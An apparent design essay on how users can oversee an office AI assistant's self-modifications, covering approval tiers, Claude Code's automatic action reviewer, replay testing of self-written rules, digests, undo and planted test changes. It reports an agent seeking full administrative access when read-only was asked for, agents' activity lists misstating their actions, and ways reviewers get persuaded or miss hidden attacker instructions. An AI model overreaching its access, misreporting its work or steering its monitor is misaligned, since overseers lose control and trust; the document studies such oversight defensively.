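Chrome's model predicts whether a user will grant a permission request, not whether granting it would be safe. None of its inputs describes what the website would do with the permission. A harmless shop and a fraudulent one would get the same prediction if they asked the same user at the same moment.

This is a tolerable weakness in Chrome because a website gets no access when the user overlooks a quiet prompt, so the 51% who didn't notice the prompt were mostly spared an interruption. But an agent's notice describes a change that is already in force and stays in force if the user overlooks it. A user who missed half of these notices would be living with changes they knew nothing about.

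Relying on predicted approval can also put dangerous changes in too low a tier. Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a model trained on their answers would have classed those commands as good candidates for a quiet notice. A designer can safely move a change up a tier when users are likely to refuse it, because a likely refusal is a good reason to ask. Moving a change down a tier should require evidence about what could go wrong.

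Google uses separate signals to detect abuse. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) describes systems that look for websites coordinating to send scams and compare how many messages a site sends with how much time people spend on it. Chrome can then withdraw the site's permission, and Google can limit how fast the site sends messages. These signals concern how a website behaves after it receives permission. A designer could collect similar evidence about an agent, such as how often users reverse a particular kind of change or correct the work that follows from it.

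### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer decides

An automatic reviewer for an agent has to judge risk directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that sorts a coding agent's actions into three tiers:

- The first tier contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user has specifically allowed. These go ahead without review.
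- The second tier contains edits to files inside the current project. These also go ahead, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
- The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A language model reviews each of these before it happens.

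The review has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check, instructed to block anything doubtful. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with step-by-step reasoning. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns control to the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to persuade the reviewer that something was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. The reviewer also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. An assistant's reviewer should likewise judge a self-modification from the change itself and an independent record of what the user said.

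More than twenty rules describe what to block by default. Several cover self-modifications, including changes to the agent's own permission settings and new scheduled jobs, and another covers turning off logs. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer noticed that this was far more access than the person had asked for.

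The first published error rates show what each stage contributes:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If the office assistant's reviewer had the error rates in the first two columns, its first stage would flag 3.7 of the month's 4 harmful changes and 34 of the 396 harmless ones. The second stage would reduce these to 3.3 harmful changes and 1.6 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the remaining alerts would then be about harmful changes, compared with one in twelve for the invented reviewer used so far. The invented reviewer is only about as accurate as the first stage alone, which is a reasonable assumption because a note about someone's preferences gives a reviewer less to go on than a command to delete files.

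The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite their history. An assistant's reviewer could similarly take a user's approval of twenty replies as permission to send the next one without showing it to the user.

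Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against it. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Among flagged real sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested. These figures don't cover sessions that nobody flagged.

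Performance depends heavily on how clear the user's instructions are. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found an overall miss rate of 81%.

Anthropic's second tier, which covers project files, would also need to change before an assistant could use this system for self-modifications. An agent that keeps its instructions in ordinary workspace files, as OpenClaw's does, could rewrite them under this tier without review, because the change would look like a routine file edit. Version control would keep the old text, but the user would have to know it had changed to restore it.

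### Testing a change before it becomes permanent

An automatic reviewer predicts what a change will do, but software can sometimes try the change out. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a harness, a program that runs around an agent, to test new rules that the agent writes for itself. It works in four steps:

1. The harness scores the agent's work as it goes and detects when progress stalls or gets worse.
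2. It records the problem where the agent can find it.
3. The agent examines what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it, which takes effect provisionally.
4. The harness replays up to three earlier failures of the same kind with the new rule in place. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions in which some part of the work had gone well.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. If Δ is the score with the new rule minus the original score, the rule becomes permanent only when both of these conditions hold:

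- Δ ≥ 0.05 for the problem the rule was meant to fix, in at least one of the failed cases
- Δ > −0.05 for every score in every replayed case

Suppose the office assistant writes a rule to look up a missing exchange rate before filling in an expense claim. The rule raises the score for a failed claim from 0.40 to 0.70, so it meets the first condition. But it also makes the assistant look up rates for claims that don't need them, which lowers the score for a previously successful claim from 0.90 to 0.80, so the harness rejects the rule. The agent can't edit the scoring program, the stored cases or the record of decisions.

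Tayebati and colleagues ran the harness with four models on three sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness made 1,244 of them permanent. The harness based 383 of its rejections on replays. In 211 of those (55%), the rule had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. A person reading such a rule would probably have approved it, because it addressed a real problem and the damage appeared in a different task.

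The true share of rules with side effects may be higher, since the harness checked no more than two protected cases at a time. For kinds of tasks it couldn't replay, it checked only whether the original problem became less common over the next three sessions, not whether the rule caused damage elsewhere. It rejected nothing on the command-line tasks, where it could never use replay.

Agents with the harness scored higher than the same agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The experiment didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad ones. Testing also raised total spending to 1.72 times the original amount and made tasks take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

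Replay would work well for many of the assistant's skill edits. For example, the harness could run an edited expense skill on last month's claims and compare the totals. Replay would work less well for preferences, because a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" might pass every test of task completion but lead the assistant to drop a safety warning that the tests don't check for. A new permission might also pass, since more access usually makes an agent's tasks easier. The harness can therefore reduce the number of faulty changes that reach the user, but the user still has to decide how much authority the assistant should have.

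### How tiers fail

Tiers can lose their value when too much ends up in the top one. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where, between 2019 and 2021, the software generated 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners produced almost half of the alerts. The designers of an agent's tiers would face similar pressure to rate changes too high, because people will ask why a harmful change got a low rating, but nobody will complain about any one unnecessary alert.

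Regular review can reverse this drift. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) describe an expert panel that lowered the ratings of 99 of a medical centre's 201 most frequent alerts. A designer can also limit how many kinds of change belong in the top tier, so that adding one means reconsidering another. If a month has unusually many dangerous changes, the extra ones should be queued and take effect only after approval.

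A tier with many alerts isn't always bad, though. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital corrected the dosage rule for a nasal spray used by children. Prescriptions flagged under that rule rose from between 2 and 4 a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, the system stopped 85% of them, so most of these alerts were worth having. A designer should check how often people act on a tier's messages before deciding the tier is too large.

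The opposite failure, rating a harmful change as minor, is harder to detect because few people look at changes rated minor. Google deals with a similar problem by still showing loud prompts for 15% to 30% of the requests that qualify for a quiet one, to check whether people would still refuse them. An agent could send immediate notices about a small random sample of minor changes for the same reason.

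Such a sample would help the designer much more than the individual user. Suppose the office assistant records 370 changes rated minor each month, one of which is harmful. A 1% sample would add about four notices a month, but it would include a harmful change only about once every eight years. Across 10,000 users, the same sampling rate would catch about 100 harmful changes a month. If users recognized and reported even some of them, the designer could learn which kinds of change were rated wrongly.

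Small changes can also add up to a serious one. The assistant might save separate notes to keep emails under 100 words, leave out background information and skip greetings. Each is harmless, but together they could make its messages to clients seem rude. Tayebati and colleagues measured a version of this problem. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness initially raised the average score by 0.017 on a set of office and app tasks. By the last quarter of the tasks, the agent was scoring 0.016 lower than without the harness. The average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and every permanent rule had passed its own test.

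The harness had a second check for this purpose, which replayed stored cases with all active rules in place. It flagged drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could miss a smaller decline spread over many tasks. The researchers don't know whether the rules contradicted each other or gave the model too much to read.

A reviewer should sometimes rate related changes as a group, comparing the result with a fixed earlier version of the agent. If the reviewer compares each version only with the previous one, many small changes could add up to a large one without anyone noticing. A group that makes a serious difference should go into a higher tier, even if no single change in it would qualify alone.

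### The office assistant's tiers

The assistant's user had 13 approval requests a month. Suppose the user adds two "never" rules, one against sharing documents outside the company and one against submitting expense claims the user hasn't seen. These rules cover three changes on the earlier list, the two permission changes and the skill edit. The system refuses all three and records the refusals, which leaves 10 approval requests a month.

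The table sorts the month's 400 proposed changes. The numbers, including the harmful changes in each tier, are invented.

| Tier | What happens | Which changes belong here | Changes a month | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | The change waits for the user's approval | The user knows something relevant, and the change has consequences nobody could undo, widens the assistant's authority or weakens oversight | 10 | 1 |
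| Moderate | The user gets a quiet notice straight away | The reviewer flags the change, and it affects many tasks or its effects would be hard to notice | 20 | 2 |
| Minor | The change goes into a record to read later | All other changes, including refused ones | 370 | 1 |
| All changes | | | 400 | 4 |

The automatic reviewer flags about 43 changes a month. Of these, 10 become approval requests, 3 are settled by the "never" rules, and 20 produce notices. The note "Prefers short, simple answers" gets a notice because the user is unlikely to spot its effect. One notice is about a skill that contains a script and is waiting for the IT department. The other 10 changes, such as a note that gets the user's meeting hours wrong, are easy to notice and undo, so they go in the record with the 357 unflagged changes.

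The user now sees 30 messages a month, or about three every two working days. One in ten is about a harmful change, compared with one in a hundred if the assistant reported everything. Thirty is close to 25, the number of reviews after which attention starts to fall in the reviewer-capacity model.

The 20 notices are the least reliable part of this design. If the user overlooked half of them, as people did with Chrome's quiet prompts, about one of the two harmful changes in that tier would stay in place. So each notice should also appear in the record, marked as more important than the entries around it.

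## Reporting minor changes afterwards and letting users undo them

The office assistant's record gains 370 minor changes a month, plus a copy of each of the 20 quiet notices. A periodic digest summarizes these changes after they have taken effect, and a user is more likely to read it than the full record. The digest spares the user hundreds of interruptions, but a harmful change stays in force until the user opens the digest, recognizes the problem and reverses it. More frequent digests can shorten that delay, and a better undo function can reduce the damage that remains afterwards.

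### Phone notifications in batches

The best experiment on batching concerns phones. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, built an Android app that controlled when notifications arrived and tested it on 237 smartphone owners in India. Everyone received notifications as usual for a week. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to spend two weeks receiving them as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. People could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening they rated their day on scales from 1 to 7.

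| Average rating | As usual | Hourly batches | Three batches a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and more productive than those with ordinary notifications, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who got no notifications were more anxious and found it no easier to concentrate.

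A later trial with 205 people, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), also found drawbacks to removing notifications. After a week without them, people used their phones as much as before and felt no more productive, but they had a greater fear of missing out. Both results count against keeping a record that users never hear about, though the danger with an assistant is somewhat different. People who turn off phone notifications know that friends and colleagues may be trying to reach them, but someone who never hears about an assistant's changes may feel calm because they don't know they are missing anything.

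Fitz and colleagues measured how people felt. They did not measure whether people read the batched notifications or missed something important, which matters more for a digest. The effects were also modest. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they excluded 108 people who had completed too few of the surveys. They also did not test any schedule as infrequent as a weekly summary.

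The researchers suspect that being unable to change the app's settings added to participants' anxiety. In earlier research, people who silenced their own phones, and could turn the sound back on, did become more attentive. An assistant's users should likewise be able to choose how often the digest arrives.

### Automatic updates that users misunderstood

Automatic software updates resemble self-modification more closely, because the software changes while its user is doing something else. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) interviewed and surveyed 37 graduate students about updates on their Windows 7 laptops, then compared their answers with the laptops' logs. None of the students had formal training in managing computers. By default, Windows downloaded each update, showed a brief message, and installed the update at 3 a.m. if the user had not already done so.

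Twenty-eight of the 37 misunderstood what their computer was doing. Fourteen thought that Windows only notified them of updates, when it was installing them. Two thought automatic updates were on when they were off. Wash and colleagues partly blamed automation. People learn how a system works partly by making decisions about it, and Windows had automated most of the decisions, so its users were poorly prepared for the few that remained.

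Of the 35 people who described their intentions clearly, 21 had a computer that wasn't doing what they wanted. These misunderstandings weren't always harmful, since 12 of the 21 computers were more secure than their owners intended. The other nine were less secure. Installing updates by default is easy to defend when nearly all of them are worth having. The same argument supports letting an assistant make minor changes without asking, since 369 of the 370 are harmless. But this default gives the user no way to find the harmful one.

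People's intentions were also a poor guide to their behaviour. Of the 22 people who said they wanted to install updates themselves at a convenient time, eight never did, and Windows installed the updates for them. A digest also depends on people dealing with something later, but an assistant has no equivalent of automatic installation, so a bad note stays if the user never reviews it.

### How often to send a digest

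The best interval between digests balances the time a user spends reviewing them against the harm that builds up between reviews. Suppose the user reviews a digest every T days and each review takes c minutes. Harmful changes enter the record at a rate of λ a day, and each wastes h minutes a day until the user finds it.

Reviewing then takes c/T minutes a day on average. A harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, so it waits an average of T/2 days and wastes hT/2 minutes. With λ of them arriving each day, the harm comes to λhT/2 minutes a day. The total daily cost is

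C(T) = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / λh)

For the office assistant, assume that a review takes 5 minutes and that a harmful change wastes 4 minutes a day. The user doesn't catch about two harmful changes a month until the digest review, the one rated minor and one whose quiet notice the user overlooked. With 20 working days in a month, λ = 0.1 per working day. The best interval between reviews is √(2 × 5 / (0.1 × 4)) = √25 = 5 working days, or one week.

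| Interval in working days | Minutes a day spent reviewing | Minutes a day lost to harmful changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.25 |

Using an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only a quarter. This helps because a designer will have only rough estimates of λ and h. Because of the square root, the best interval would also only halve if each harmful change wasted four times as much time.

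However, c should include only the effort that each review adds, such as opening the digest and remembering what the assistant has been working on, because the user has to read the same number of entries in a month whatever the interval. If that added effort took 1.25 of the 5 minutes and reading entries took the rest, the best interval would be 2.5 days.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that engineers have long used models of this general kind to schedule inspections of railway tracks and drains. The version here assumes that every review finds every fault, but people often miss faults when they read lists. If the user recognizes only half of the harmful changes in a digest, the best interval between reviews depends on whether a missed change appears again.

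If each digest repeats a change until the user deals with it, a harmful change stays in place for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half an interval. The harm term becomes 1.5λhT, and the best interval falls to √(5 / (1.5 × 0.4)), or about 3 days. If each digest lists only new changes, a missed change never reappears. More frequent digests then speed up the discovery of only half the harmful changes, so the best interval rises to √(2 × 5 / (0.5 × 0.4)), or about 7 days. The other half stay in place indefinitely, so the longer interval is not an improvement. A digest should therefore repeat some older changes, especially those the assistant uses often.

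### Checking an agent partway through a task

Zhou and colleagues studied the same trade-off within a single task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Most of the agents they reviewed let people confirm the result only at the end. Seven of the eight people in a preliminary study disliked this. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

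The researchers built a model to calculate when an agent should stop for a check. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time to confirm the work so far and the expected time to find an error and redo the steps after it, given each step's chance of going wrong. It works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, to find the next checkpoint that minimizes the expected total time.

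They then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, and the agent made its mistake at the same point both times. With the checkpoints, people took 13.54% less time on average (229 seconds instead of 265). Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and most disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

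Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Early errors do more damage because the agent builds on them, and the same is true of a wrong fact that an assistant records about a new user in its first week. A new assistant could send digests more often at first and space them out later. The interval formula supports this, giving a best interval of 2.5 days if harmful changes arrived four times as often in the first month.

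But Zhou and colleagues planted an error in six of each person's seven trials, so the office assistant's user will find an error much less often when checking. The model also assumes that people recognize an error when they check. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they noticed something odd but expected the agent to fix it by itself.

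### How digests fail

A digest can fail simply because users don't open it. If the office assistant's user has a 50% chance of opening each weekly digest, and unread changes carry over to the next one, the average wait before they see a harmful change rises from 2.5 working days to 7.5.

A user who opens the digest may still not reach the entry that matters. With about 93 minor changes a week and 5 minutes to read them, they have around 3 seconds for each. A chronological list would put a note about document fonts above one with the wrong meeting hours if the assistant saved the font note first.

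People can also look directly at an important line and do nothing about it. This can happen in airliners, whose automation has many modes and sometimes switches between them without any action by the pilot. A small display shows the current mode. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk about this problem, describes an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. All of them flew only the 747-400 in their jobs.

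Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a study in which researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would not start its descent at the planned point. Only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was set in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the part of the display that showed the wrong mode but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

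Mumaw and Billman can't tell whether the nine pilots failed to take in what they saw or didn't know what the mode would do. Either way, the display showed only an abbreviated name, "VNAV ALT", and the pilots had to work out the consequence themselves. A digest entry such as "Scheduling preferences updated" also leaves out the consequence, while "The assistant will no longer offer meetings before 11 a.m." states it. Even so, the assistant's user has less reason to look than a pilot does, and much less training in what to look for.

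A digest can also be wrong. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study was a mismatch between what an agent listed and what it had done. One agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so anyone who checked only the list would have approved the wrong date.

Summaries can also misstate what other people said. In December 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's AI-written notification summaries had attributed to it a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

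The program that runs the assistant should therefore build the digest from its own log, as it does for approval requests. A language model can group similar entries and shorten them, but every line should link to the exact text that changed. The model should not decide alone which changes to leave out, because the user can't notice an omission by following links.

### Letting users reverse a change

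Undo can use the version history in the program's log, and opening an entry in the digest should show the old and new text side by side. Users should also be able to correct an entry instead of deleting it, so that they keep the useful part. For example, they might change "Prefers short, simple answers" to "Prefers short answers to questions about scheduling".

Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators set a rule on how many clicks it takes to reach memory controls, so that users can find them easily. A link from the digest straight to the entry would let users reach it in one click when they have a reason to.

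Undo should apply to one change at a time. Restoring the whole assistant to last Monday's version would remove one bad note along with about 90 harmless ones, many of them useful. If that is the only choice, people may put up with the bad note or turn memory off. *Betrayed By Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) found a similar reaction among Windows users. Those who had a bad experience with one update often decided against later ones, including updates that mattered for security. Even an unwelcome change to a program's appearance could have this effect.

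### What remains after an undo

Restoring the old text doesn't always restore the old behaviour. Tallam, who proposed scoring an agent layer by layer, tested this with an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. In the interactions that followed, users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memories in place.

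In each condition, the agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch when some of the data was missing. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

| Self-description | Memories from the interactions | Decisive-style score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 |

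The edit raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. The restored agent also matched its self-description less closely, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 in the other conditions. A user who inspected the file would have seen the careful description back in place and might reasonably have concluded that the problem was fixed.

The restored agent differed from the original only in its memories, so the remaining shift must come from them, apart from chance and errors by the scoring model. But the experiment can't show that the edit caused those memories. The users kept asking for speed and confidence, so an agent with the original self-description might have recorded much the same thing, but Tallam didn't test this. The experiment was also very small, with one model and five questions, and it relied on another model for scoring.

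Tallam ran a second test on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and measuring differences between answers directly instead of asking a model to score them. After the restoration, the difference in meaning from the original agent's answers was still about 80% of what it had been before. This is limited evidence, because the memories were 50 fixed questions and answers about software that had nothing to do with the edit. The remaining difference may exist only because adding any text to a model's context changes its answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the test can't rule this out. The models in both experiments were small and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the 68% figure is not a sound basis for planning.

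The underlying problem is still likely to affect real assistants, because deleting a note doesn't remove what the assistant has built from it. When a user reverses a change, the program should list what the assistant saved while the change was in force and mark the entries that seem to depend on it, so the user can remove those too. The program could also rerun a recent question to show whether the answer has gone back to what it was before the change.

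Tallam argues that undo works less well the longer people wait, because the consequences of a change keep spreading. The interval formula instead assumes that each harmful change wastes the same amount of time every day until the user finds it, and none afterwards. If the damage grows, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

### A weekly digest for the office assistant

The draft below covers an invented week in which the assistant made or proposed 98 changes, not counting those that needed approval. It arrives on Monday morning instead of Friday afternoon because people tend to ignore messages when they are about to finish work.

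| Part of the digest | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Changes with wide effects (5) | The assistant now gives shorter answers to all your questions. It saved "Prefers short, simple answers" after your message on 2 June. **Compare two answers / Limit to some tasks / Undo** (Four more entries follow.) |
| Changes worth checking (3) | The assistant no longer offers meetings before 11 a.m. Until Wednesday it offered them from 10 a.m. **Edit / Undo** (Two more entries follow.) |
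| Changes your rules blocked (1) | The assistant asked for permission to share documents outside the company. Your rule refused it. |
| An older change still in use (1) | Since 14 May, the assistant has counted supplier invoices as routine mail. This affected 2 messages last week. **Keep / Undo** |
| Routine changes (89) | 76 notes, 10 skill edits, 2 instruction edits and 1 schedule you asked for. **Open the list, most used first** |

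The first part repeats the week's quiet notices, in case the user overlooked them. The second lists changes that the automatic reviewer flagged but that are easy to notice and undo. With the blocked change and the older one, that makes ten entries. At half a minute each, they take the 5 minutes assumed for a review.

Suppose the user presses "Undo" beside the note about short answers. The program finds that, while the note was in force, the assistant shortened the templates in two skills and saved another note to leave background information out of reports. The program shows all three changes with their old and new text and offers to reverse them as well. The user might keep one of the shorter templates and reverse the rest.

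Few people will open the list of 89 routine changes, so a harmful change that the reviewer didn't flag could stay there for a long time. Sorting the list by use gives the user a better chance of seeing it. A wrong note that the assistant consulted 14 times last week would be near the top, and if it stayed in heavy use, the program could choose it as the older change in a later digest. Unused notes would be near the bottom, but a wrong one does no harm until the assistant uses it.

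## Checking whether people still read the notices

Approval requests, quiet notices and digests work only if users read them, and a designer can easily miss it when users stop. Most software already counts approved requests, clicked notices and opened digests, but these counts don't show whether a user would catch a harmful change.

### What approvals, clicks and opens leave out

An approval rate, such as the 97% among Claude Code's users, doesn't show whether people refused the right requests. Opens and clicks are no better as measures, because a digest may stay open for only two seconds, and people can look straight at a problem without acting on it, as the airline pilots did with their mode display.

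People can look diligent in an activity log and still miss an agent's errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did, where they looked and how they rated their own oversight during programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken, and sometimes wrong without visibly failing. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it.

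### Faster review and false confidence

A new design can make people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's trace, the record of its steps that users can inspect. The new trace listed what a correct answer required and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight finished answers, four with the old trace and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

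| | Old trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the third row are inferred from the paper's averages. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old trace and none with the new one. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the designs.

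Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own report, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. If a designer tested a new digest only by timing users and asking how sure they felt, a similar result would look like a success.

More evidence doesn't have to cause false confidence. In the consent ledger experiment, Hossain and colleagues measured people's confidence against their results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure that a harmful change is safe scores 0.81 on that decision, while someone who is 60% sure scores 0.36. The average was 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the full log and 0.143 with the ledger.

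### Four better measures

| Measure | What it counts | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of harmful changes that users reject or reverse | Plant harmless test changes that a careful user should reject |
| Wrongly rejected harmless changes | The share of harmless changes that users reject or reverse | Show users a random sample of their refusals later and ask whether they wanted the change |
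| Time to reversal | How long a harmful change stays in force before someone undoes it | Use the program's log, including changes that nobody undid |
| Recall of a recent change | The share of users who can identify something the assistant changed in the past day | Ask one multiple-choice question |

Hossain and colleagues measured the first two together because an interface can raise the catch rate just by making people reject everything. A user who refused all 10 of the office assistant's monthly requests would have a perfect catch rate, but the assistant would be useless.

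Time to reversal is misleading if it leaves out changes that nobody reversed. Suppose users undo 4 of 10 harmful changes after one day and 2 after five days, and never undo the other 4. The median time to reversal is one day for the 6 reversed changes but five days for all 10.

Recall scores need to be corrected for guessing. If 55% of users pick the right change from four options, and those who don't know guess at random, then only (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 40% knew the answer. Recall shows that users got the message, but not that they would have recognized a problem in it.

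### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted tests on baggage screeners for many years. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener's ordinary record shows almost nothing about what they would miss. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item to the image of a real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to earlier ideas about radar monitoring and industrial inspection, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

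The planted images also make threats less rare, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets. They give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and they can reveal fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of checkpoint screeners whose detection of planted items began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy.

The best evidence that these tests measure real performance comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners overall caught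 only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images, so planted tests overstate how many real threats people catch. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a link between the two measures in one dataset but not in another.

The method has several side effects that would probably also affect tests of an assistant's users:

- **Familiarity.** Detection rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether screeners improved or got to know the images. They recommend replacing the easy images when average detection approaches 90%.
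- **Unrealistic tests.** Screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method.
- **False reassurance.** Once the system reports that a bag contains no planted threat, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.
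- **Extra work.** After catching a planted item, the screener has to inspect the same bag again without it.
- **Pressure on staff.** Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low.

### Planting changes in an office assistant

A planted change should be harmless, but the user should have enough information to see that it is wrong. Suppose the user told the office assistant in March to send the weekly report only to their manager. A planted approval request could propose sending it to the whole department and show the March instruction beside the proposed change. Approving it would do no damage because, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the program would discard the change whatever the user chose.

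The program should create the tests and keep them out of the assistant's memory. Otherwise, if a user approves a test by mistake, the assistant might learn, for example, that the user likes to share reports widely. Two people should agree beforehand that a careful user would reject each test, since reasonable users disagree about many changes. The program should reveal the test as soon as the user answers. If the test replaced a real request, the program must then show that request.

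Fake notices planted as quiet notices or digest entries need a time limit, because a user who believes one may act on it. For example, someone who reads that the assistant no longer offers morning meetings might tell a client so. The program could reveal these tests at the end of the day, before the false information spreads far.

Planted messages test only the last step. The designer could covertly test the whole system by sending a misleading email to a copy of the assistant that can't affect real accounts. This would show whether the assistant saves a bad note, whether the automatic reviewer flags it, and whether a person reading the resulting notice rejects the note.

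### How many tests a team needs

Suppose 20 colleagues use the office assistant, and each gets two planted approval requests a month. They catch 30 of the 40, a catch rate of 75%. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives the 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

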